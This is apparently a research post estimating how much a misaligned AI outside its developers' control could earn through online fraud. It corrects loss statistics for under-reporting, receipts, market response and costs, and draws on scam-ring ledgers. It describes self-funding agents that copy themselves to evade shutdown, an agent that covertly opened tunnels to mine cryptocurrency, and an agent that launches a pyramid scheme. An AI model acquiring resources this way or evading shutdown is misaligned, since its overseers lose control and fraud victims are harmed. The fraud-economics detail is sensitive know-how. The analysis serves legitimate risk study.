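# Human fraud as a guide to what a misaligned AI could earn: where the comparison fails

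## The comparison and the estimate built on it

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. People who study the risk from such systems often want to know how fast one could gather resources if it escaped its developers' control and ignored the law. No such AI has a published income, so analysts turn to the nearest group that does, people who commit fraud online. Governments publish yearly figures for the losses that victims of online fraud report. The analyst takes such a figure and estimates the AI's income by assuming it could capture some share of that total.

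### Why an AI would need money, and how much is enough

The argument that a misaligned AI would seek money does not depend on greed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a tendency to acquire resources and keep options open whatever the goal. In its example, a system that manages a company's supply chain does the job better with backup suppliers, its own computing resources and no interruptions, so it has reason to secure all of them. The same holds for almost any other job. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) applies the point to money, which makes nearly every other aim easier to reach. It also cites a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. The case is evidence that a system can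 start acquiring funds uninstructed, but it has no bearing on whether one could run a fraud, because the agent made money from computing power without deceiving a customer or an investor.

Money matters here mostly because it buys compute, the processing power (mainly specialised chips) that AI systems run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of an AI that funds itself. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by getting and spending resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. Such an agent must work without real-time oversight, fund itself without a fixed sponsor, be able to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change.

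Qu and colleagues arrange the road to such an agent in four levels. A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and its money. At Level 2 the agent holds its own funds and covers its own costs, although anyone who shuts down its host still stops it. A Level 3 agent starts new copies (a copy is one running instance of the same model) faster than others can take them down. Level 4 adds the ability to revise its own strategies and code as platforms and markets shift. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 turns on a break-even condition:

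E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Expected revenue over some period, E[R], must at least equal operating cost. The five costs are running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and covering the waste from failed attempts.

This is a low bar. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose maker reports running costs of roughly a dollar an hour. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168. The two figures come from different systems, so they give only a sense of scale. Agents are also quickly becoming able to do lawful paid work. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, as a sign that agents were far from earning a living. In November 2026,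 Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

An AI that only breaks even does not grow, though. To judge whether one could grow, we need to know how much profit it could make, including from crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may find that illicit markets pay substantially better than lawful ones, even if its designers never intended it to enter them.

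### The five stages of a fraud

Fraud is the natural crime to use for the comparison. Most of it happens through screens and telephones, so it is easier to imagine an offender without a body committing fraud than burglary. The equipment is also cheap. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which the fraudster builds an emotional bond with a victim and then steers them into a fake investment. One interviewee, a trafficking victim, put the price of a ready-made fake investment website at a little over $200. There are also public figures that approximate what fraud takes in. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025 and $20.877 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before. Fraud in the narrower sense accounts for $17.7 billion of those losses.

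A fraud ring is a group of people who obtain money by deception as a continuing business. The largest ones work from scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often victims of trafficking, run online scams. Gressel and colleagues divide the romance-baiting scam into three phases that end with the victim's payment. Following the money until somebody can spend it gives five stages:

1. Finding victims. Low-level workers send messages in bulk, ask new contacts about their work, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems too poor or too wary.
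2. Persuading. Workers of the same rank spend weeks or months building trust, from scripts and under quotas.
3. Collecting. Workers must now hand the victim over to senior staff, who bring the victim onto the fake platform, often allow a small real withdrawal, and then press for larger and larger sums.
4. Making the money spendable. Launderers pass the proceeds through chains of transactions, so that the ring can use them without an exchange, a bank or the police stepping in.
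5. Dividing it. The claimants include the launderers, the managers, the compound that supplies offices and lodging, and whoever provides protection from local authorities. Workers come last, and the compounds charge them inflated prices for amenities, which keeps them in debt.

In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13%, some 40 people, handled extraction, laundering, technical infrastructure and management. No money comes in until the third stage, so an AI able to do the work of the 87% could not be assumed to collect 87% of the money. *From Sicilian mafia to Chinese "scam villages"* (2019) found the same pattern in rural districts in China that each specialised in one type of scam. The effort comes early, the money arrives near the end of each case, and some targets get away at almost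 the last minute.

Estimates of what AI could earn from deception tend to leave out the work of turning a successful deception into money. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) calculates the hourly profit from deceptive emails that a language model writes for each recipient. The calculation uses an industry figure of $136 for each success and omits the time needed to turn a click into revenue. The study acknowledges that its profit figures are probably too high as a result.

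Collecting the money can also require someone to turn up in person. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in 2025 of couriers collecting cash or gold from victims' homes or other meeting places, with losses of $311.8 million. The average loss was roughly $430,000 per complaint, about twenty times the average across all internet crime.

### From a market figure to an income

The usual inference starts with the amount fraudsters take each year, X, and assumes that an AI could win a small share of that market, s. It concludes that the AI could earn s times X a year. If X is the FBI's total and s is 1%, the AI could earn about $209 million a year.

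One per cent of the fraud market, a share that appeals largely because it sounds modest, amounts to about 10,000 complaints of average size a year, or 28 a day, each carried through to payment. The value of a 1% share also depends on the type of fraud. The FBI's figures put the average loss at about $1,100 per phishing complaint and about $123,000 per complaint of business email compromise, in which criminals trick a firm into sending a payment to the wrong account. One per cent of phishing losses is about $2 million a year, while 1% of business email compromise losses is about $30 million. Different types of fraud require different skills and face different obstacles, so an AI would not necessarily hold the same share of each.

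Multiplying a share by a loss figure also passes over several corrections, which fit in one line:

A = [L·u·k·e·s·(1−c) + V]·q

Here A is what the AI gains in a year and keeps. The last column of the table lists what an analyst assumes by computing only s times L.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the shortcut takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| L | Reported loss: what victims tell an authority they lost | The chosen authority covers the right crimes and countries |
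| u | Correction for losses that nobody reports | Victims report everything (u = 1) |
| k | Part of victims' losses that reaches the fraudsters | All of it does (k = 1) |
| e | Change in the size of the market | The market stays as it was after the AI enters (e = 1) |
| s | The AI's share of the market | An AI can complete all five stages and compete with human rings |
| c | Costs as a part of receipts | Running the fraud and laundering the proceeds are free (c = 0) |
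| V | Income from defrauding AI agents | Only people and firms are victims (V = 0) |
| q | Retained share | The AI keeps or reinvests everything (q = 1) |

L·u is everything victims lost. Multiplying by k gives receipts, the part that reaches fraudsters. The factors e and s convert the receipts of today's fraudsters into those of the AI, and (1−c) subtracts the cost of running the fraud and making the money spendable, leaving the surplus. V covers AI agents (AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or paying), a kind of victim that the loss statistics hardly capture. The factor q removes whatever the AI consumes or loses to others.

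Some of these corrections raise the estimate and others lower it. For u alone, beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate more than seven times the FBI's total.

The factor e is the easiest to forget. Two Microsoft researchers, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florencio, argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* that phishing resembles an overgrazed pasture. Victims are a resource open to everyone and slow to regenerate, so each new phisher lowers the yield for the rest, and the situation settles only when the average phisher earns no more than he could by doing something else. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley says that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return. The FBI's totals have kept climbing, which suggests that the supply of victims as a whole is not yet exhausted,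 but the return per fraudster could still be falling.

Defenders also respond when new scammers enter the market. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a market in which some apparent victims are AI decoys meant to waste scammers' time. In that model, the average scam operation loses money once decoys make up 60% of targets. That share is far-fetched for now, but an analyst who adds a large automated scammer and holds the rest of the market fixed is assuming that nobody reacts.

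The loss from a transfer that a bank recalls belongs in k, because the money never reached the ring, while a launderer's fee belongs in c, because it is taken from money that did arrive. Entering the same fee in both places understates the AI's income. V is outside the bracketed cost term, so it has to be entered net of its own costs. The break-even condition of Qu and colleagues corresponds to c = 1 and V = 0, but their cost terms are those of an honest online worker, and a fraudster also has to pay for at least laundering and bought identities.

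As an example with invented numbers, let L be $20 billion, u 2, k 0.5, e 1, s 1%, c 0.5, V zero and q 0.8. The shortcut gives $200 million and the formula gives $80 million. This money buys h·A/p chip-hours, where h is the fraction of A that the AI can spend on compute and p is the price of one chip-hour. If h is 0.5 and p is $2, the $80 million pays for 20 million chip-hours, or about 2,300 chips running for a year. This is in addition to the compute that runs the fraud, which is already included in c.

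Errors in the factors multiply because the factors themselves are multiplied. If u, k, e, s and (1−c) could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the highest estimate of A would be about a thousand times the lowest. Errors in opposite directions would usually partly cancel, but a single figure for A still deserves suspicion.

### AI as actor and AI as tool

Nearly all the available data concern criminals who use AI, not AIs acting on their own aims. The FBI's report, which calls AI a tool, counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. It notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved, so a complete count would be larger. But that count would still measure money that people collected, and the AI earned none of it.

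In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that "tool" no longer fits systems that plan and act, and treats an AI agent as an actor. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user sets a lawful objective and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse from misalignment by responsibility. In misuse, a person deliberately employs AI to do harm, while in misalignment the system generates harm despite good human intentions. Marino and Juels separate both from rogue AI, which has escaped human control altogether. The useful test for estimating income is who can spend the money. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. The agent is plainly a misaligned actor, but if the operator can still empty the wallet, the proceeds add nothing to the AI's own resources.

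All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 into 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies, which workers then copied and pasted. None described AI running the whole trust-building stage, let alone a complete scam. The main obstacle was price, because trafficked labour still cost less than access to a model. That finding is probably out of date, since models have become cheaper and far more capable. The division of labour may last longer, because insiders considered extraction and laundering too critical to automate, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the final extraction even where AI takes over the earlier conversations. Data on criminals' use of AI are therefore useful for the first two stages of a fraud, but contain very little about an AI that must also collect, launder and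 keep the money.

Self-sovereign agents fall between the two cases. Qu and colleagues assume that their agent pursues objectives its developer set, so it can fund itself without being misaligned. In the three arrangements they describe, the agent keeps its earnings in its own wallet, shares a wallet with the developer, or keeps a private wallet and passes part of any surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If the developer regularly empties a shared wallet, the agent's retained share is near zero, however much it earns.

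## Choosing a fraud figure and finding what the fraudsters received

The first three factors of the formula, L·u·k, convert a published loss figure into receipts, the money that reaches fraudsters. The choice of loss figure matters a great deal because recent totals range from $17.7 billion to $442 billion a year.

### What the FBI counts as fraud

The FBI's headline figure of $20.877 billion is too broad because it covers all internet crime, including data breaches and ransomware. The $17.697 billion that the FBI attributes to cyber-enabled fraud is a better starting point. It comes from 452,868 complaints across sixteen crime types. Investment fraud ($8.65 billion), business email compromise ($3.05 billion) and fake technical support ($2.13 billion) make up 78% of it.

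The choice of sixteen fraud types is a little odd. It excludes phishing, although many frauds begin with it, and includes extortion, although that works by threat. Extortion accounts for a fifth of the complaints but less than 1% of the money lost, so it barely affects the total but lowers the average loss, which is about $39,000 per fraud complaint.

The FBI also attaches labels such as "cryptocurrency" and "AI related" to complaints that already have a crime type. Losses with the cryptocurrency label come to $11.37 billion. Adding them to the $8.65 billion of investment fraud losses gives about $20 billion, but this counts $7.28 billion twice.

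Nearly all of these losses are American; complaints from other countries account for almost $1.6 billion of the $20.877 billion. A fraud ring in Southeast Asia can defraud people almost anywhere, as could an AI, so the FBI's figure covers only part of the market open to either.

### Correcting for losses that nobody reports

Most victims never complain to an authority, which makes any reported total too low. The FTC (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission, has tried to work out by how much. Its database of consumer complaints held about $12.8 billion in fraud losses for 2024. For the reporting rates, the FTC used a study that matched customer records from nine of its enforcement cases against the complaints in the database. Where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained. Where it was higher, 6.7% had. Dividing the reported losses by those rates gives, in billions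 of dollars:

0.154 / 0.020 + 12.6 / 0.067 ≈ 196

The FTC's own figure, from unrounded inputs, is $195.9 billion. The trouble is that none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, while losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the database. The 6.7% rate is thus a guess for nearly all of the money. The FTC therefore ran a second calculation, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more did complain:

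0.154 / 0.020 + 0.791 / 0.067 + 11.8 ≈ 31.3

The $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion estimates differ only because we don't know how often people report large losses. If complaints captured a quarter of the money in large losses, the total would be about $67 billion.

Neither extreme is convincing. In an operation called Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and warns them. It reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not yet know they were being scammed. Some would presumably have found out later and complained, but it is hard to believe that all of them would. But someone who has lost $100,000 has much more reason to fill in a form than someone who has lost $500, so a rate of 6.7% for both moderately large and ruinous losses looks too low.

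The two calculations imply a u of about 2.5 and about 15 relative to the FTC's database. These multipliers do not apply directly to the FBI's figure. For 2025, the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, or about $5,300 per report. The FBI's average loss per complaint is more than seven times that. If people with large losses are more likely to report, the FBI's total should need a smaller correction. The analyst also cannot add the two agencies' totals, because the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC's database.

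The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) starts from the FBI's loss figures. The advocacy group scaled them up using research on under-reporting, some of it from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, and arrived at $119 billion or more for 2024, about seven times the FBI's total. Its figure of $148 billion for 2025 implies much the same multiple. In July the Consumer Federation of America (2026) said that a newly measured category, AI-enabled fraud, had added $6.3 billion to its total. This is also about seven times an FBI figure, the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI. The FBI already counts those complaints under a crime type, so if the group scaled up the AI figure and added the result to the rest, it counted that money twice. The error would be small beside $148 billion.

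### Asking people what they lost

Surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a sample of adults directly. The best-known global figure, $442 billion, comes from *Global State of Scams* (2025), a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit. About 23% of respondents said they had lost money to a scam in the previous twelve months. For each market, the alliance multiplied the adult population by the share who had lost money and by the average loss. In the United States, 558 of 2,500 respondents had lost money, which scales to 59.6 million adults. At an average of $1,087 each, that comes to $64.8 billion.

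Much of the gap between $442 billion and the FBI's $17.7 billion is geographic, since the United States accounts for only about 15% of the survey total. The rest reflects losses that are never reported to the FBI, including many small ones. Shopping scams, where the goods never arrive, were the type respondents had encountered most often.

Other errors make the survey's estimate too low. To remove exaggerations and typing mistakes, the alliance dropped at least the top 2% of reported amounts, and up to 5% in some countries. This is reasonable because each country had only a few hundred victims, so one false answer of a million dollars could dominate the average. But a small minority of victims lose most of the money, at least in the FTC's data, so trimming the top probably discards real losses too. A survey of individuals also largely misses what companies lose to business email compromise.

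The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion, far above the alliance's 2025 figure of $442 billion. The drop isn't evidence that fraud declined, because the alliance extrapolated the 2024 figure to the whole world's population, while the 2025 figure covers only the 42 markets and uses stricter data cleaning.

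Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a second American survey, done with the Stop Scams Alliance, reached almost the same national total as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. But it found about a quarter as many victims, 15 million compared with 59.6 million, which implies an average loss of about $4,500 instead of $1,087. The agreement on the total must be partly luck. The disagreement about the number of victims matters more for estimating an AI's income, because that number determines how much work it takes to collect the money.

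A US total of $65 billion to $70 billion is still the most reasonable central figure, if treated as uncertain by a factor of two or more. It lies between the FTC's extremes, and the FTC's method gives this figure if about a quarter of the money in large losses appears in complaints.

### From losses to receipts

Some of the money that victims report losing never reaches a fraudster. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to business email compromise, but its bank recalled the transfer. A complaint like that can add the full amount to a loss total even though the fraudsters receive nothing. In 2025 the FBI and its banking partners acted on 3,900 such incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take.

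That is 58% of the money at stake in the cases where the FBI stepped in, but only 3.8% of all reported fraud losses. If the loss total still includes the frozen money, and the fraudsters received all the rest, k would be about 0.96. But k must vary by type of fraud, because freezing works mainly through banks. About 84% of investment fraud losses involve cryptocurrency, against less than 3% of losses from business email compromise, so banks have a better chance of stopping payments in business email compromise. Even if every frozen dollar had come from that crime, its k would be about 0.78.

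Refunds are harder to interpret. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey, 30% of victims who told their bank or payment provider about a scam recovered at least part of their money. This figure can't be used directly in k because it counts people, not dollars, and because a bank that compensates a customer out of its own funds takes nothing from the fraudster. The alliance asked for losses before any recovery, which overstates what victims ended up losing but suits an estimate of receipts fairly well. Money that police seize after it reaches the fraudster belongs in q, the retained share.

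Paper profits also inflate the figures. A fake investment site might show a victim who paid in $50,000 a balance of $200,000. If the victim reports losing $200,000, three quarters of the reported loss never existed. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters*, which sets out the method for its 2026 surveys, acknowledges that victims may confuse promised profits with actual losses. The alliance now has respondents choose a range before giving an exact amount, asks those with larger losses to confirm their answers, and throws out losses above a year's household income unless the respondent can explain them, for example by debts. Analysts can't make comparable checks on old complaints. The error also grows when they correct for under-reporting. At a reporting rate of 6.7%, each dollar of imaginary profit in the complaints becomes about $15 in the adjusted total.

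Double counting has the same effect. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but some people file more than once. Recovery scams, in which a fraudster offers to get a victim's lost money back for a fee, are a particular problem. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about them in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, and cautions that victims may have included what they lost in the earlier scam. If they had already reported that scam, the same loss may be counted twice. The $1.4 billion is about 8% of fraud losses, so double counting from recovery scams can't be larger than that.

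Subtracting all the frozen money and all the recovery-scam losses would leave 88% of the $17.7 billion. Paper profits, transfers that banks recall without the FBI, and the small withdrawals that rings allow to win a victim's trust would lower that share further, but nobody has a good number for these. A k of 0.8 is therefore a plausible illustration, not a measured value. Strictly, duplicates and paper profits are errors in L, so correcting L for them and also including them in k would subtract them twice.

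One per cent of $17.7 billion is $177 million, and 80% of that is about $142 million. The table shows the same calculation for the other totals, with both assumptions unchanged.

| Loss figure | Losses covered | Total | 1% share | Receipts at k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | Reported online fraud, mostly US | $17.7 billion | $177 million | $142 million |
| FTC, 2024, low | US, assuming victims report every large loss | $31.3 billion | $313 million | $250 million |
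| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | US adults | $64.8 billion | $648 million | $518 million |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | $68 billion | $680 million | $544 million |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | US, scaled up from FBI losses | $148 billion | $1.48 billion | $1.18 billion |
| FTC, 2024, high | US, assuming victims rarely report large losses | $195.9 billion | $1.96 billion | $1.57 billion |
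| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Adults in 42 markets | $442 billion | $4.42 billion | $3.54 billion |

All but the first of these totals already include unreported losses, so an analyst who uses them should set u to 1. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 25. A mistake about k matters much less, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.96 raises the estimate by only a fifth.

### Why a newcomer would not earn the average

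Even a perfect market total would be a poor guide to what one new entrant takes, because fraud rings vary widely in size. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a call-centre network in Noida that had defrauded more than 600 Americans, with losses of over $48.7 million according to the FBI's complaints. A month earlier, officers in San Diego had acted against a network with more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims and losses of over $40 million. At the high end, the FTC has sued IM Mastery Academy, an investment-training business, alleging that it took more than a billion dollars from consumers worldwide.

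A 1% share of the FBI's fraud figure would thus be more than three and a half times the total losses that complaints attribute to the Noida network, and those losses may well have built up over several years. Noida was also unusual. Known victims of the two call-centre networks lost about $80,000 each, compared with an average of about $37,000 across all complaints of fake technical support and government impersonation. Police and prosecutors tend to pursue large cases, so the rings with public figures are probably bigger than most.

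Complaints are even less useful for finding receipts per worker. Police arrested six people in the Noida case and nineteen in the San Diego case. Dividing losses by arrests gives about $8 million per person for Noida and $2 million for San Diego, but police rarely catch everyone, so the difference probably reflects whom they could reach more than how much each worker brought in. A ring's own ledger is much better evidence, since it can show how much money came in, who brought it in and how many workers brought in nothing.

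Without a ledger, an analyst can still convert an estimate of receipts into a workload. Suppose an organisation the size of the 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues described received $142 million a year. Each person, counting managers and launderers, would have to bring in about $470,000. With k at 0.8, that would take five paying victims per person per year at the FBI's average loss for investment fraud, or fifteen at its average for all fraud.

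Uneven receipts also make the average misleading. Imagine ten fraud rings, one taking $91 million a year and the others $1 million each. The average is $10 million, but nine of the ten take a tenth of that. A newcomer with ordinary skills and contacts should expect about $1 million. An AI might do much better, but showing that would require an argument about its abilities, because the average is not evidence of them.

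A new entrant also changes the total that fraudsters receive. Suppose a hundred equal rings share $100 million, and one more arrives that is just as good. If most of the promising victims already have a fraudster working on them, total receipts might rise only to $100.2 million, which is about $992,000 for each of the 101 rings. The newcomer enlarges the market by $200,000, its marginal contribution, and takes the other $792,000 from its rivals. People who study the harm to victims need the $200,000 figure, but the $992,000 figure is the relevant one for the AI's income, because money diverted from rivals is income too. In the formula, e is 1.002 and s is 1/101.

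One small entrant hardly lowers the average ring's income. An AI running as many copies as a hundred rings have workers would lower it noticeably, because its copies would compete for victims with each other as well as with people. Multiplying the average ring's income by the number of ring-sized groups an AI could run therefore overestimates what the AI would earn, unless the supply of victims grows with the number of groups.

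It is safer to estimate the AI's share from the number of cases it could complete. If it could carry n cases a year through to payment, with an average loss of v, it would receive n·v·k. A thousand cases at the FBI's average fraud loss of $39,000 come to $39 million in losses, or about $31 million in receipts if k is 0.8. That is 0.2% of the FBI's fraud figure and 0.02% of the FTC's high estimate, but the AI's income is the same whichever total is used. This method therefore doesn't need the disputed correction for unreported losses, and it uses the market total only to check that enough victims exist.

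The loss per case then becomes the main uncertainty. A thousand cases at the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's American average of $1,087 would yield less than $900,000 in receipts. The $39,000 figure comes from people who complained to the FBI, and the $1,087 figure comes from survey respondents after the largest losses were removed, so the loss in a typical case open to an AI could be far from both.

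## What an AI would not have to spend: wages and personal consumption

Leaked records from two call-centre groups that sold fake investments by phone give a better idea of what a case is worth. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, Swedish Television and their media partners published the records' contents in 2025. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, the smaller group, in Georgia, had about 85 staff and received $35.3 million from over 6,000 people in just under three years. The larger one, with offices in Israel and several European countries, had at least 480 staff and received $247 million from nearly 27,000 people in four years.

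That comes to about $5,900 and $9,100 per victim, far more than the survey average of $1,087 and far less than the FBI's $39,000. Per staff member, it is roughly $147,000 and $129,000 a year, so a 300-person ring with receipts of $142 million would have to take in more than three times as much per person as either group. Victims got very little back. Daily Maverick (2025) puts withdrawals from the larger group's platforms at $7 million, or 3% of deposits, which is one measured value for the small repayments that lower k.

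The amount the owners could keep depends on costs (c) and the retained share (q). An AI looks very different from a fraud ring in both, because it draws no salary and has no use for personal luxuries.

### Where a ring's receipts go

Finding victims is expensive. The call centres bought the details of interested people from marketing firms, which attracted them with online advertisements. Qurium (2025) reports that the larger group paid these firms at least $11 million in twelve months. That is 18% of average annual receipts of about $62 million, or some $1,600 for each victim who paid. Financial Mirror describes one victim whose details cost at least €1,000.

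Collecting the money costs nearly as much. The call centres relied on unlicensed payment services that supplied bank accounts in the names of front companies. *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money* (Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues, 2025) found that these services charged 10% to 17%. One earned at least $650,000 in about eight months by charging 13%.

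Pay varies much more. *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) describes payroll sheets from a trafficked Indian worker in a Cambodian compound. Each member of his team had a monthly target of $10,000 and received $800 for meeting it, plus a gradually rising share of anything above it. A few payouts exceeded $5,000, but many were in the low hundreds, and people who missed the target got less or nothing. The worker estimated that 40% of the workers in his compound were there willingly and earned about $5,000 a month, which Hansen thinks may be an exaggeration.

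A worker who just meets the $10,000 target is paid 8% of receipts. Earning $5,000 under this scheme means bringing in more than the target, so dividing $5,000 by $10,000 does not show that willing workers cost half of what they bring in. If the cut above the target were 20%, a worker would have to bring in $31,000 to earn $5,000, and pay would be about 16% of receipts.

Wages are only part of the cost of labour, though. A recruiter had sold the man to the compound for $5,000, or about $420 a month if he stayed a year. The compound also has to house, feed and guard its workers. Hansen considers these fixed costs high and concludes that the business is profitable because of forced labour. Rent seems to be minor. DVB (2026) cites financial statements, found by Reuters in one compound, that show managers charging the gangs several thousand dollars a month. That is less than a single worker's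 target, and some gangs were still behind on their payments.

The fullest accounts come from a related trade, the online sale of counterfeit or unauthorised medicines. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analysed leaked data from three programmes in this trade, with more than $185 million in sales. The programmes paid independent advertisers, called affiliates, a commission on each sale. For one programme, RX-Promotion, the paper used balance sheets covering seven months of 2010 and $7.8 million in revenue. The table compares RX-Promotion's figures with a rough account of the larger call-centre group. The call-centre column assumes average pay of $2,000 a month, a 13% fee on all payments, and 5% for premises and technology.

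| Share of receipts | Call-centre group (partly assumed) | RX-Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms or affiliates | 18% | 38.1% |
| Payment services | 13% | 13.2% |
| Staff | 19% | 4.1% |
| Goods and shipping | 0% | 17.6% |
| Premises, technology and everything else | 5% | 10.7% |
| Left for the owners | 45% | 16.3% |

RX-Promotion's owners kept more than 30% in their best month, but lost money in at least one other month while the programme could not process payments for controlled drugs. In chat logs, the operators of the other two programmes put the owners' share at 10% to 20%. These programmes mostly shipped real pills, which a pure fraud would not need to do. Without that cost, RX-Promotion's owners would have kept about 34%.

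Some published profit figures leave wages out. Sancho and Fuentes, in *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, report that MaxiDed, a web-hosting company for criminals, made $679,741 on revenue of $3.4 million over seven years, a margin of 20% before wages, office space and equipment. At least five administrators ran the company. If five were each paid $1,000 a month, the wage Sancho and Fuentes assume for each employee, their pay would have totaled $420,000 and reduced the margin to about 8%. An AI would not have to pay the administrators, so the 20% margin is more relevant to it.

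### How much an AI would save

Removing staff costs from the call-centre column raises the surplus from 45% of receipts to 64%. If average pay were $4,000 a month, the human owners would keep only 27%, but the AI would still keep 64%. The wage assumption therefore affects the AI's advantage over its human rivals but not what it would earn.

On the figures in the RX-Promotion column, an AI that shipped nothing, employed nobody and did all the affiliates' work itself would keep more, about 76%. This is too high, because the affiliates paid for their own advertising and infrastructure out of their commissions, and an AI would have to buy at least some of that. The share from the call-centre calculation is too low, because it assumes that the AI buys all its leads at the human price. Together, the two results suggest a c of roughly 0.25 to 0.35 for an AI, before the cost of running the model,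 compared with 0.55 to 0.65 for a human ring that ships no goods.

An AI's lack of a wage bill does not justify raising an estimate of its earnings that is based on victims' losses, because the usual shortcut already sets costs (c) at zero. It would justify a higher estimate only if the analyst had started from a ring's profit, such as the 16.3% that RX-Promotion's owners kept.

An AI also saves least where human labour is cheapest. If a scam compound pays 8% of its receipts in wages, an AI running the same scams would save only that 8%, unless it also avoided the cost of guards, dormitories and recruiters.

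Human rings also make their workers bear much of the cost of failure. At GlavMed, one of the three medicine programmes, the median affiliate earned commissions of $292 a year. Across the programmes, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75% to 90% of revenue. Affiliates who sold nothing cost a programme almost nothing. But an AI has to pay for every copy it runs, including the copies that talk to people who never send money. Qu and colleagues' break-even condition includes a separate term for failed attempts, which could be large for a fraudster.

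| What happens to the cost | Examples |
|---|---|
| It vanishes | Wages, commissions and bonuses; recruiters' fees; workers' food, housing and guards; the owners' homes, cars and parties |
| It remains | Advertising and victims' details; payment and laundering fees; servers, web domains and phone lines; payments to officials and partners wherever the fraud depends on them |
| It is new | Running the model, including on failed attempts; spare copies and cash reserves in case a host shuts the AI down; people to stand in wherever someone insists on dealing with a human |

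One of the remaining costs, that of turning cryptocurrency into cash, could shrink. *Money talks* (Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 large Dutch investigations and found that even cybercriminals turned at least part of their digital money into cash. In one case, customers who sold bitcoin for cash anonymously paid a 7% commission, much more than regular exchanges charge. An AI has little use for banknotes, and it would avoid that fee if it could buy what it wanted with cryptocurrency. It would still have to get the money out of the victim's bank account, and the call centres paid 10% to 17% for that.

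### What offenders do with their profits

Researchers know much more about what criminals buy than about how much of their income they save. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, reviewed the mostly European research and concluded that offenders spend a large part of the proceeds on a hedonistic lifestyle. Some offenders reinvest in crime, and others hide cash behind walls or under the bed. Profits are probably distributed very unequally, but Levi and Soudijn found no valid figures on this.

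Asking offenders directly doesn't work well either, because the authorities can still confiscate any money an offender admits to having. When Dutch researchers sought interviews, an advocacy group of former prisoners refused to cooperate, partly on the grounds that talking about money was "not done". Records of confiscated property are full of cars, boats and jewellery, but Levi and Soudijn point out that these may be what drew the investigators' attention. Offenders who quietly save their money are less likely to appear in the records.

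Fraudsters' luxury spending is also weak evidence of what share of their income they save. JAMnews reports that the Georgian call-centre fraudsters spent their money on travel, lavish weddings, parties and expensive jewellery. Qurium reports that the man whom the second-in-command called her boss had recently acquired a $100,000 Range Rover. The car cost about 0.3% of what the group took in, so he could have bought several and still saved most of his share.

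The most detailed evidence on investment comes from *Profitability, Power, or Proximity?* (Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg, 2014). The paper covers 150 Dutch organised crime cases from 1996 to 2011 and identifies 1,196 assets in 124 of them, almost all property or companies. Half of those 124 cases had five assets or fewer. Fraud and money laundering made up only a quarter of the cases but accounted for almost half of the assets, because a few businessmen had very large portfolios. Offenders mostly invested close to home, in houses and in familiar businesses such as shops, restaurants and transport firms. They rarely held shares in companies they had nothing to do with.

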